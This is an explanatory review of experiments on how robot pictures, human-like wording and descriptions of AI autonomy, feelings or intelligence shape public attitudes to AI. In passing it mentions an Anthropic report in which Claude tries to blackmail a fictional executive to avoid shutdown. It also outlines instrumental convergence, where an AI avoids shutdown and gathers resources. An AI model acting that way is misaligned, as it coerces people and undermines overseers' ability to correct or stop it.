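The best test of whether pictures of AI change opinions is an experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, which ran from 17 to 27 March 2020 as part of a NORC survey of 1,936 US adults, a nationally representative sample. Everyone read a definition of AI. They were also randomly assigned to read a sentence presenting AI as social progress (it can improve lives), a sentence presenting it as a Pandora's box (it could end humanity), both, or neither.

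Chance also decided which pictures they saw:

- 461 people saw none.
- 453 saw virtual assistants, in the form of an Amazon Echo Dot speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri.
- 474 saw two real personal robots, made by SoftBank and Huawei. The researchers picked models that looked somewhat human, but not so human that they would make people uneasy.
- 548 saw menacing film AIs, namely a Terminator, the logo of Skynet and the robot Ultron from the *Avengers* films.

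The study paired four texts with four sets of pictures, making 16 combinations with about 120 people in each. Participants then said how far they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the answers on a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the progress sentence and 2.41 among those who read the Pandora's box sentence. The difference is statistically significant but small (Cohen's d = 0.17). The control group, which read neither sentence, averaged 2.50, and people who read both averaged 2.55. Neither of these groups differed significantly from the others, so it is unclear whether the progress sentence raised support, the Pandora's box sentence lowered it, or both.

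Bingaman and colleagues expected the real-world devices to raise support and the film villains to lower it. Averaged over the four texts, the pictures made no significant difference. If they had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about a quarter of the time (p = .25). The experiment was large enough to rule out a strong effect, but not a weak one. More likely than not, it would not have detected a true difference of 0.1 of a point between the film villains and no picture, which is more than half the gap between the two sentences.

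However, the effect of the pictures depended on the text beside them. This is called an interaction, and it can exist even when the average effect is zero. Suppose a Terminator makes an alarming sentence more convincing and lowers support by 0.2, but looks ridiculous beside a hopeful sentence and raises support by 0.2. Its average effect is then zero, although it influenced both groups of readers. In the experiment, support was highest (2.70) among people who read the progress sentence beside the Echo Dot and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the Pandora's box sentence beside the film villains. The interaction was significant (p = .01) and accounted for about 1.2 percent of the variation in support, compared with 0.6 percent for the text and 0.2 percent for the pictures.

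The gap of 0.48 between those two groups is more than twice the gap between the texts alone, but it probably exaggerates the effect of a matching picture. With 16 groups of about 120 people, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 0.29 through chance alone. Both extremes came from pairings in which the picture and text convey the same message, which supports a real effect because it would seldom happen by chance. But the researchers had asked only whether pictures and texts would interact, without predicting how, and they explained the pattern afterwards. They suggest that people may not have known what to conclude from a picture of AI until they read a sentence with a similar meaning.

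They also tested whether the effects varied by gender, education, age, party or attendance at religious services. Five of these 15 tests were significant, compared with about one expected by chance. For example, the pictures affected men and women differently, but the paper does not report the direction of the difference. An average effect near zero may therefore hide opposite reactions in different groups.

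The results are also harder to interpret because every participant read a definition of AI. They read that computers can carry out "thought processes similar to humans", and that some describe this as "computers being able to think for themselves". One of the critics' main objections to humanoid robots is that they give people this idea. Even participants who saw no robot had read it, so seeing one could add less. The experiment also didn't test pictures without text.

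The data also predate ChatGPT, when a smart speaker was the AI many Americans knew best. Today's readers have used chatbots or seen others use them. Only a new experiment could show whether they would find the Terminator sillier as a result or, after months of news about rogue AI agents, more convincing.

No experiment appears to have varied only the picture beside a text about superintelligence. *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* (2025), from the University of Portsmouth, involved 228 adults. Some looked at pictures of human-like robots, watched videos of them making human gestures and read a story about people interacting with them. Their negative attitudes towards robots fell, with a d of 0.37. That is a before-and-after difference, so it cannot be compared with the d of 0.17 for Bingaman's sentences. The control group saw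 none of the material, so demand effects may have played a part. The study also did not test the pictures separately from the videos and story, just as the chatbot experiment by Silva Luna and colleagues combined the portrait with a name and tone.

### Why a picture may do little beside a text

Research on war news offers an explanation. In *A Clearer Picture*, Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2015) showed 1,082 American adults news about the conflict in the Central African Republic, which few of them knew much about. One picture showed victims, and a matching 277-word article stressed the duty to help them. Another picture showed armed militants, and its article stressed the risks of getting involved. Some participants saw only a picture, for ten seconds, some read only an article, and others saw a picture with an article that either matched it or clashed with it.

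Everyone then rated their support for military intervention, and how likely they were to discuss the conflict, donate money, sign a petition or protest. Both scales ran from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for the version about victims than for the one about militants.

| What people saw | Support for intervention | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | +0.34 | +0.41 |
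| Article only | not significant | not significant |
| Both: difference made by the picture | not significant | +0.32 for donating money, not significant overall |
| Both: difference made by the article | +0.23 | not significant |

The pictures changed opinions about intervention when shown without an article, though the effect was only just significant (p = .05). When participants also had an article to read, the article affected those opinions and the pictures did not. Powell and colleagues' explanation is that pictures attract attention and arouse feeling, but readers need text to tell them who did what to whom and why before they can take a position on a policy. Pictures may still help by drawing people into the text. Participants spent an average of 122 seconds on an article with a picture and 92 seconds on one without, although reading times varied so much that this difference could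 be chance.

Bingaman's experiment measured opinions about policy and always included a text. Powell's pictures also made no difference under those conditions. Powell's results suggest that a picture of the Terminator beside a definition of AI has little effect because readers take the meaning from the words. They also suggest that Bingaman's team might have found a larger effect if they had asked about donating money or signing a petition.

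The explanation has some weaknesses. The groups who saw only an article were half the size of those who saw only a picture, so an effect of the article was harder to detect. When the researchers compared the two directly, pictures had a significantly stronger effect than articles on willingness to act, but not on support for intervention. All the effects were small. The experiment also doesn't explain why Bingaman's matching pairs stood out. Bingaman and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that matching pictures and texts work best together, but Powell and colleagues found no significant interaction between them. Bingaman's team also cites two experiments on climate change for comparison, but pictures reinforced the text in only one of them.

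Pictures of AI may also have weaker effects than pictures of war. Powell's pictures of victims worked mainly through sympathy, and they showed real people whom readers could help. A still from *Avengers* shows a fictional character, and viewers know that no one was hurt. Any picture of a superintelligence is also fiction or a symbol.

### Repeated exposure, video and pictures without an article

Bingaman's participants saw their pictures once and answered immediately afterwards. The critics are more concerned with the effect of seeing the same robots for years. A single viewing is little evidence of that effect, because participants had already had years of exposure. The first *Terminator* film came out in 1984, and people in the group without pictures could easily have had it in mind. The experiment measured the effect of one more Terminator picture, which could be close to nothing even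 if earlier ones had shaped how people imagine AI.

Some of Dihal and Duarte's participants described this slower kind of effect. A researcher from Nigeria had tried to imagine an illustration for a report on African women in AI and "couldn't think of anything beyond brains and neurons and blue". This is one person's recollection, but it concerns what people can picture, which questions about banning or funding AI would not detect. To study repeated exposure, researchers would have to show people different pictures over weeks or months and measure their views well after the last one.

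Video is also largely untested. A film can show a robot moving, give it a voice and a story, and build viewers' fear of it over two hours. The null result for three film stills and logos therefore does not show that the films themselves have no effect.

People often see pictures without reading the article, for instance in search results, on a poster or while scrolling past a headline. Powell's results suggest that pictures have more influence in these situations, since they changed opinions about intervention only when there was no article. But the researchers had told the participants who saw only a picture that it was about the conflict. A robot on a poster may come with less explanation, which leaves more room for the viewer's own ideas about AI.

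The complaint about responsibility would be the easiest to test. Researchers could give participants the same report of a harmful mistake by an AI system, show half of them a picture of a humanoid robot and the other half a picture of the engineers who built the system, and ask who should pay for the damage.

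## Human-like and machine-like wording

Journalists, companies and researchers often use anthropomorphic language for AI, meaning words that attribute human capacities to it. They say a model "thinks" about a question, "decides" on an answer and "hallucinates" when it gets the facts wrong. Critics argue that this language makes the public overrate what AI can do.

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND before showing that the programs understood anything. He wrote that a researcher who does this "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell extends the criticism to the tests that developers use to compare AI systems. Researchers name a test after a human skill such as reading, a program scores well on it, and journalists write headlines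 saying that computers are getting better than humans at reading. AI has improved so much since 2021 that some of these headlines are now less misleading. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Mitchell's remedy as plainer language. For example, a writer could replace "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer".

Critics expect that human-like wording may lead people to trust a system too much, to assume that a program good at finding patterns is also good at ethical judgement, or to blame the wrong party. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that responsibility looks less clear when writers say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured, tested and released the system. It adds that such wording feeds the belief that AI is beyond human control. The same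 words could therefore make some readers too trusting and others too frightened.

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes describing a system in human terms, which it calls "anthropomorphization by description", from building a system that behaves like a human, which it calls "anthropomorphization by design". A newspaper does the first when it reports that a chatbot "thinks", and a company does the second when it gives the chatbot a human name, a friendly tone and the habit of calling itself "I". The distinction matters here because people can encounter a superintelligence only through descriptions, while much of the research on human-like AI is about design.

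### Six articles in two versions

The most thorough test of human-like description is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Between January and May 2026, the researchers used Prolific to recruit Americans without a background in computing or AI. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles, and answered questions again. The researchers kept the 815 people who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about the articles.

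Two packets explained large language models, using a company's introduction to the subject, a magazine feature and OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model. Two others explained recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. The researchers chose articles that were neither for nor against AI and edited each set into two versions, one with human-like wording and one with neutral wording.

The human-like versions use verbs that people associate with humans and present the AI as the one acting, as in "AI is crafting content" rather than "AI is being used to produce content". According to the human-like packet on language models, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The neutral packet has "the mechanisms behind them" instead.

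At least one of the edits changed the meaning of the text, although they were supposed to preserve it. In the human-like packet, a team at OpenAI is working out how to "stop a hypothetical superintelligence from going rogue". In the neutral packet, the team is researching ways of "ensuring predictable and reliable outcomes from very advanced AI models". The neutral packet therefore left out the idea of a rogue superintelligence as well as the human-like wording, which should have made it easier to find a difference between the groups.

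Participants answered five groups of questions. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. They also rated statements about humans losing control of AI, said whether AI would match or replace human workers, judged how well testing can make AI safe, and said whether AI is good or bad for society. For each of the 13 measures drawn from these answers, the researchers compared the change among readers of the human-like articles with the change among readers of the neutral ones.

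With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining measure, whether AI will be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years. No difference between human-like and neutral wording was statistically significant for either technology.

People who read the human-like version of a text about language models rated AI's effect on society at 2.33 afterward, compared with 1.97 for those who read the neutral version, but the gap between the groups was just as large before they read it (2.20 and 1.84).

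### Losing control of AI

Of the five sets of questions, the one on losing control is closest to the debate about superintelligence. The table shows average agreement with the statements in that set, on a five-point scale, and the change in two other opinions. It includes a fifth group of 97 people, who read articles about catastrophic risk. Because of rounding, some changes differ by 0.01 from the difference between the averages shown.

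| Articles | Readers | Loss of control, before | Loss of control, after | Change | Change in view of AI's social impact | Change in confidence in safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Language models, neutral | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
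| Recommendation systems, neutral | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Catastrophic risk, unedited | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.40 | −0.32 |

Agreement that humans might lose control fell in every group, even among people who had just read about catastrophe, probably because the statements changed. Participants first rated mild claims, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and after the reading rated stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. The fall is therefore not evidence that reading made people less worried. The wordings can still be compared, because everyone rated the same statements in the same order.

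Averaged over the two technologies, agreement fell by 0.52 points among readers of the human-like articles and by 0.55 among readers of the neutral ones. This difference is tiny, and the Bayes factor is 7.1 in favour of no effect. The factor is 4.9 for recommendation systems alone but only 1.9 for language models alone, which is inconclusive. Language models are the more relevant case because they are much closer to superintelligence than film recommendation systems are. For language models, the human-like wording left readers 0.12 points more worried than the neutral wording, in line with what Brookings fears. The published p-value (.12) implies that the data fit anything from no effect to an increase of about a quarter of a point.

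The subject of the articles mattered more than their wording. Agreement fell by about 0.35 points among all readers of the articles on language models and by about 0.72 points among readers of the articles on recommendation systems. The language-model articles discussed the risks of future systems that nobody fully understands, so their readers had more reason to accept the stronger statements.

These Bayes factors also depend on a rival hypothesis of large effects, with a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale. A typical effect under that hypothesis would be about 0.4 points, which is as much as the articles on catastrophe changed people's view of AI's social impact and more than most people would expect from a change of verbs.

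Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis for each technology with a rival hypothesis that predicted effects half as large, and they describe the results as generally consistent. The evidence mostly pointed in the same direction but was much weaker. The number of measures favouring no effect dropped from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems, and most of the rest became inconclusive. The experiment is good evidence against a large immediate effect of wording but weak evidence against a small one.

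### The articles about catastrophe

The researchers included a fifth group to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind at all. Its packet contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and an Anthropic report in which the model Claude tries to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid a shutdown. The researchers shortened these texts but did not change the wording.

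These readers' ratings of AI's effect on society became less positive, falling from 2.25 to 1.85, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. Their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85, with a Bayes factor of 37. The test on loss of control was inconclusive.

That last result is surprising because the articles were largely about AI escaping human control. The change of statements probably hid an effect. Agreement fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points in the other four groups, so a fall of only 0.14 suggests that the articles on catastrophe raised agreement. Compared with readers of the language-model articles, this group ended up about 0.2 points more worried than expected from its starting point. Judging from the published p-values, chance would rarely produce a gap of that size. Hou and colleagues could not detect the gap because they tested only the change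 within the group.

Opinions on both social impact and safety testing became slightly more favourable in all four other groups, so neither answering twice nor the new questions about testing can explain why readers of the catastrophe articles became more negative. Demand effects may still have played a part.

The fifth group had no control text of its own, such as the same articles in neutral wording. Hou and colleagues suggest that people may respond more to the substance of a text than to its style. This is plausible, but the articles on catastrophe combined alarming substance with very human-like language, including AIs that deceive, seek power and "backstab" their allies, and also featured a famous scientist with regrets. The experiment cannot show how much each of these contributed, or whether the articles would have been as persuasive without the human-like verbs.

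Participants also described a screenshot of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. Readers of the catastrophe articles used more such phrases afterwards. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.7 and elsewhere treat anything below 3 as inconclusive. The second screenshot also showed a different conversation, which may have affected participants' word choice. For the language-model articles, there was strong evidence (a Bayes factor of 18) that human-like and neutral wording did not differ in their effect on readers' own writing.

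### Trust in described products

Inie and colleagues had already found little effect of wording on trust. They invented eight pairs of AI products, such as two drones or two language tutors, and wrote a human-like and a neutral pitch of under 80 words for each product. In two studies with 954 participants from Prolific, people chose between the products in each pair, with one described in human-like wording and the other in neutral wording. Some questions were about which product they would trust for themselves, and others were about which would give its users better results.

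Across both studies, people trusted the product with the human-like description for their own use in 2,544 choices (51 percent) and the one with the neutral description in 2,441 (49 percent). Chance could easily produce this difference (p = .14). The split was almost identical for the question about better results.

Preferences varied by product, and people preferred human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. In the first study, the descriptions of these products used verbs of thought such as "know" and "believe", and people chose the human-like wording about 56 percent of the time. In the second study, the researchers used verbs of thought for other products, and the preference for those verbs disappeared. They described recommendation systems and assistants with verbs of independent action such as "collect" and "choose", and people still leaned towards the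 human-like versions. The kind of product therefore seems to have mattered more than the kind of verb.

A forced choice is a limited measure of trust. Several participants said they distrusted both products and picked the lesser evil, usually the one that could do less damage if it failed. If human-like wording had made everyone overrate AI in general, both products would have benefited and the choices might have looked the same.

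The neutral wording also misled some people. One pitch replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching", and a participant wrote that they would trust this product with their data "more than any AI". Another thought a product would be more accurate because it did not use neural networks, although the pitch had only renamed them "weighted networks". Inie and colleagues see this as a serious risk of neutral language. Two of the four researchers, Nanna Inie and Emily Bender, are prominent critics of human-like wording, and they still call for "higher linguistic accuracy" in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Accurate wording can be worthwhile even if it does not change anyone's trust, but it fails to inform readers who don't realise that it describes AI.

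A Chinese experiment did find an effect. In *The effects of anthropomorphic framing on senior news consumers' attitudes* (2025), Xu and Jiang showed one-minute news videos about hospital robots to 32 people aged 55 and over. The human-like scripts called a "mechanical device" a "robot doctor" and its "storage system" a "brain". Participants had slightly more positive attitudes towards the robots described in human-like terms (17.97 against 17.16, p = .029). The sample is very small, and a researcher read the questions aloud, which may have encouraged polite answers. But older people who know little about such robots may well react more strongly than Prolific users, and calling a machine a "robot doctor" is a much bigger change than altering a few verbs.

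Xu and Jiang also mention an earlier study of company employees, in which a human-like description of a robot raised trust when people saw the robot as a partner and lowered it when they saw it as a competitor. If the same is true of superintelligence, human-like wording could reassure people who expect a helper and alarm those who expect a rival.

### Chatbots that act like people

People often cite design research as evidence that human-likeness makes AI seem safer. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of the field, reports that chatbots seem more credible, and their answers less risky, when they use "I" and emotional language. The effect can backfire when the system performs badly, because users expected more of it.

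In an experiment reported in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or "bot#156", and wrote in a warm, chatty style or a machine-like one. Participants then rated how human it seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its advice.

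Writing style had the clearest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, at 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photo added 0.20 points, and the name added almost nothing. But the design did not directly change trust. The eight versions of the chatbot did not differ significantly in how competent people thought it was (p = .60) or how warmly they felt towards it (p = .28).

Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human-likeness indirectly lowers perceived risk by raising trust. That conclusion comes from people's ratings, not from the chatbot's design. For each extra point of human-likeness they saw in the chatbot, people reported 0.218 points more trust in its competence, and each point of trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. The indirect link is therefore

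0.218 × (−0.320) ≈ −0.070.

Among people with equal trust in its competence, however, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.154 points more perceived risk. The overall link is the sum of the two:

0.154 − 0.070 = 0.084.

Overall, people who found the chatbot more human thus thought its advice slightly riskier, even though they also tended to trust it more, and greater trust was associated with lower perceived risk. This link through trust was stronger among people who knew little about finance. Even among them, human-likeness may not have caused the trust, since someone who likes chatbots may rate any chatbot as both more human and more competent. Reani and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that trust lowers perceived risk. The study also concerned the risk of losing money on an investment, which is very different from the risk of losing control of AI.

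There are still good reasons to expect a chatbot's design to affect people differently from written descriptions of AI. A user of a friendly chatbot experiences its manner directly and may respond socially without meaning to. A reader who sees that a model "thinks" can treat the word as a figure of speech, much as people say that a car doesn't want to start. A chatbot's manner can also influence whether users believe its advice in the moment, while an article's verbs can influence how readers judge AI in general, which they already have opinions about.

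A chatbot's design may also weaken the effect of how an article describes it. Most of Hou's participants (89 percent) had used a chatbot. Someone who has chatted with ChatGPT may read "undergoes a more in-depth computational process" as "thinks for longer", so the neutral article would leave them with much the same picture as the human-like one. This could explain why the wording made so little difference, but nobody has tested it.

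### From one sitting to years of headlines

Hou and colleagues say that wording may still have an effect, but one that is too small to detect with 815 participants or that builds up over time. They add that even a small effect could be important when millions of people read the same kind of language. As with pictures of robots, participants had already seen such language for years, so the experiment measured only the effect of slightly more or less of it.

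The sample is another limitation. All participants lived in the United States and spoke English as their main language, and their median age was 37. Prolific users know AI better than the general public does, and critics worry most about children, older people and others who may know it less well. Hou and colleagues also note that they did not vary the order of the questions on responsibility, control and safety testing, although the order was the same for both wordings.

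The questions leave two of the critics' main claims largely untested. None of them covered whether AI understands what it writes or has experiences, although critics say words such as "thinks" and "hallucinates" encourage people to believe that it does. Readers of the articles with human-like wording could have formed a false idea of how a language model works without changing their minds about jobs or safety testing.

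Wording had no apparent effect on how much people blamed the user, the developer or the AI, but this is also a weak test of Brookings's concern. The two groups read articles that differed only in how they explained the technology, followed by identical descriptions of the harms. Brookings is concerned about how the harm itself is reported, for example whether a system "decided" to refuse someone a loan or a bank used a system that refused it. To test that, researchers would have to change the verbs in the descriptions of the harms.

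## Describing AI as independent, feeling or highly intelligent

Replacing human-like verbs with neutral ones changed little in Hou and colleagues' experiment. An explicit claim that an AI system acts independently, feels pain or is more intelligent than any human gives readers something new to believe about the system. How readers react to such a claim depends partly on what kind of mind they already think the system has.

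Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for how people judge what kind of mind something has. Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) reports an online survey of more than 2,000 people, who judged minds on two separate dimensions. Agency covers self-control, planning and morality, and experience covers feelings such as hunger, fear and pain. According to Banks and Li's *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), people see a robot as having moderate agency and little experience, a dog as having little agency and much experience, and a typical human as having plenty of both. Respondents to the 2007 survey gave God much agency and little experience, which would also fit a superintelligence that plans brilliantly and feels nothing. People tend to hold a being with agency responsible for what it does, and to think that a being with experience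 can be harmed.

Most people credit AI with some agency but hardly any experience. Banks and Li recruited non-experts at fairs, shopping venues, campus centres and a museum, and these participants rated AI in general 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience on a scale from 1 to 7. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports similar results for 14 kinds of AI. Many readers therefore already half believe that an AI acts independently, but most disagree with a claim that it feels.

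### The Corion experiments

Stories about AI often give a machine both independence and feelings, as with Data in *Star Trek*. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They define autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. An autonomous AI would set its own goals and act without human direction. Perceived autonomy and perceived sentience are how far people believe an AI has each capacity.

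The researchers began with three pilot studies of 374 Americans. People associated autonomy with independence, free will and making one's own choices. Their idea of sentience was broader. It centred on emotions, pain and pleasure, but also included self-awareness, human-like intelligence and free will. Someone who reads that an AI has feelings may therefore assume it has a will of its own.

The researchers then ran four experiments with 2,702 participants. They preregistered the experiments by recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. All participants read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and looks up and summarises information. Each description consisted of seven statements and a short example, and had a matching opposite description.

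| | Without the capacity | With the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: a statement | "cannot turn themselves on ever" | "can turn themselves on at any time" |
| Autonomy: the example | A breeze cools the room, and Corion stays off until someone needs a calculation | Corion turns itself on when a breeze cools the room, abandons its calculations and reads about wind and heat |
| Sentience: a statement | "does not have moods or emotions" | "experiences a wide spectrum and intensity of moods and emotions" |
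| Sentience: the example | Corion feels nothing when a breeze cools the room | Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays happy for the rest of the day |

Participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. They rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general. Three of these measured perceived harm, for example whether AIs "may be harmful to future generations of people". Three others measured support for bans on advanced AI, including a ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", but none of the six was about superintelligence.

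### Perceived harm and support for bans

Experiment 1 varied only autonomy. People who read about an independent Corion rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100, compared with 12 among those who read about one that was not independent. They also rated AI in general as more harmful, by about half a point on a seven-point scale (d = 0.28). Experiment 2 varied only sentience. Describing Corion as having feelings raised perceived harm by a similar amount (d = 0.32). It also raised support for bans (d = 0.30), while describing Corion as independent had no significant effect on that support.

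In these two experiments, sentience seemed at least as alarming as autonomy. Experiments 3 and 4 gave a different result. Participants in both read about a Corion that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Values of d marked "about" in the table are approximate conversions of the published test statistics.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
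| Participants | 254 | 256 | 741 | 1,451 |
| Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | 0.28 | not tested | about 0.24 | about 0.11 |
| Effect of sentience on perceived harm | not tested | 0.32 | not significant | not significant |
| Effect of autonomy on support for bans | not significant | not tested | not significant | not significant |
| Effect of sentience on support for bans | not tested | 0.30 | about −0.15 | not significant |

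Describing AI as autonomous raised perceived harm in all three experiments that tested this, whereas describing it as sentient did so in one out of three. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy makes AI seem more threatening than sentience does.

The change probably occurred because participants in Experiment 2 were not told whether Corion was autonomous. Those who read about its feelings also rated it as far more autonomous (d = 1.64), so they may have feared Corion because its feelings implied that it had a will. In Experiments 3 and 4, all participants also read whether Corion could act independently. Sentience then raised perceived autonomy much less, and its effect on perceived harm disappeared. An exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 fits this explanation, but news coverage may also have contributed, since Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT.

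The researchers also considered whether the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", which participants saw in the first three experiments, clashed with people's own understanding of these words. When they removed the labels in Experiment 4, sentience still had no significant effect on perceived harm.

The conclusion about threat is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the count of three out of three suggests. One effect can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them is small. Weighted by sample size, the average effect on perceived harm is about 0.17 for autonomy and no more than 0.08 for sentience. If the true effect of sentience is near 0.08, chance could still explain the difference. The effect of autonomy was also smallest in the largest experiment, where it was only just significant (p = .043).

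Pauketat and colleagues' meta-analysis of the four experiments found that describing the AI, Corion, as sentient changed people's overall reactions more (average d = 0.90) than describing it as autonomous (0.70). These averages cover seven outcomes, and the largest effects were on how much mind, autonomy and feeling people saw in Corion, so the higher average for sentience doesn't show that it frightened people more.

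The changes in support for bans are hard to interpret. Describing AI as sentient raised support in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4. Describing AI as autonomous never changed support significantly, even though people who saw more harm in AI were also more in favour of bans (correlations of about 0.5). Fear may still affect policy views. Even if all of that correlation were causal, an effect of 0.28 on perceived harm would raise support for bans by only about 0.14. The increase in Experiment 1 was 0.12, which was too small to distinguish from zero with 254 participants. In an earlier study that Pauketat and colleagues cite, describing robots as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research.

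Participants who read about an autonomous or sentient Corion were also generally more likely to agree that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment. In Experiment 1, describing Corion as autonomous increased agreement with statements about respectful treatment (d = 0.44) more than it increased perceived harm. Many participants evidently could see AI as both dangerous and owed moral consideration. The story of the unfair boss may have encouraged this sympathy, although all participants read it.

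All of these effects are differences between opposite extremes. No group read a description of Corion that left out its independence and feelings, so reading that it could never turn itself on may have reassured people as much as reading the opposite alarmed them. A writer who simply leaves out a claim of independence should expect a smaller change than the one in Experiment 1.

### The orthogonality thesis

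Describing an AI as highly intelligent leaves readers to guess what it would use its intelligence for. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The name comes from the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other.

Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Becoming more intelligent would make it better at this but wouldn't give it a reason to care about people, whose bodies contain material it could use. Stuart Armstrong, who also defends the thesis, asked how well a chess computer would have to play before it started feeding the hungry. The thesis is more worrying when combined with instrumental convergence, the idea that acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would usually help an AI achieve its final goal,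 whatever that goal is. Even a harmless-sounding goal could therefore bring it into conflict with people.

Some philosophers reject the separation between intelligence and goodness. Socrates held that virtue is a kind of knowledge, and some modern philosophers argue that anyone who recognises a moral reason is motivated by it. If moral truths exist and a more intelligent being is better at discovering them, learning them might make it good.

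Other objections draw on today's language models. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a model that learns from human writing absorbs human values along with human knowledge. If someone asked it for an efficient paperclip factory, nothing in its training would make turning living tissue into paperclips a plausible next step. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) similarly argues that broad intelligence includes common sense, because language models' choices match human judgement far better than the choices of AIs in science fiction do.

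These are reasons to expect capable language models to know what people value. But the thesis denies only that intelligence and good values must occur together, which is compatible with their often doing so. A model can also give an ethical answer without acting on it, as Claude's attempt at blackmail in the Anthropic report illustrates.

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, accept that more capable models currently tend to agree more with human moral judgements, but attribute this to deliberate safety training. A member of the public who trusts a machine because it is clever may therefore be roughly right about current products for the wrong reason, and would be mistaken about a clever machine that had no such training.

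### Does a smarter machine seem more moral?

Myers and Everett tested whether people make this inference in four pilots and five main studies, all preregistered, with about 3,900 people in Britain recruited through Prolific. Most of the studies described an invented AI called OmegaAI, and the five main studies also included a man called Tom. In some studies, each participant read that experts had found OmegaAI's intelligence to be either extremely high or very low. In others, each participant rated OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough made it far more intelligent. Participants rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they thought OmegaAI was, usually on scales from 1 to 7.

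The table shows the effect of higher intelligence on ratings of AI. The pilot results and several other figures come from the supplement to Myers and Everett. For Studies 2a, 2b and 3, the morality column shows moral motivation. Some studies compared separate groups and others compared the same people's answers, so the directions of the effects are more comparable than their sizes.

| Study | What differed | Morality (d) | Trust (d) | Danger (d) |
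|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Experts expect AI to far exceed human intelligence, or never to match it | +0.48 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| Pilot B | An AI identifies a promising vaccine, or gives useless answers | +0.63 | +1.13 | −0.22 |
| Pilot C | An AI like ChatGPT becomes superintelligent | +0.22 | −0.16 | +0.80 |
| Pilot D | A basic AI becomes a superintelligent autonomous agent | +0.38 | +0.37 | +0.68 |
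| Study 1a | Very high or very low intelligence | +0.76 | +1.16 | 0.00 |
| Study 1b | A jump from very low to superhuman intelligence | +0.78 | +1.02 | +0.01 |
| Study 2a | High or low ability to achieve goals | +0.89 | +1.32 | −0.08 |
| Study 2b | A jump in the ability to achieve goals | +1.07 | +1.05 | −0.17 |
| Study 3 | Expected change after such a jump | +0.92 | +0.78 | +0.46 |

Higher intelligence made the AI seem more moral in every study. Demand effects could explain part of this result in studies where people rated the same AI twice, but the effect also appeared when separate groups each read one description. However, Study 1a nudged participants by asking them to answer "given" OmegaAI's high intelligence.

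Intelligence made AI seem less lacking in morality, but that is a weaker belief than expecting a superintelligence to be kind. In Pilot A, even people who expected AI to far exceed human intelligence rated it as less moral than the average human, and so did participants in most of the other studies that asked for this comparison.

The word "moral" can also mean that a system understands right and wrong, and intelligence might well improve that understanding. Studies 2a, 2b and 3 therefore separated moral competence (knowing the norms, predicting harm and explaining judgements) from moral motivation (wanting to help, avoid harm and be fair). A highly intelligent psychopath might have the competence without the motivation. Participants also read that intelligence here meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal OmegaAI was pursuing.

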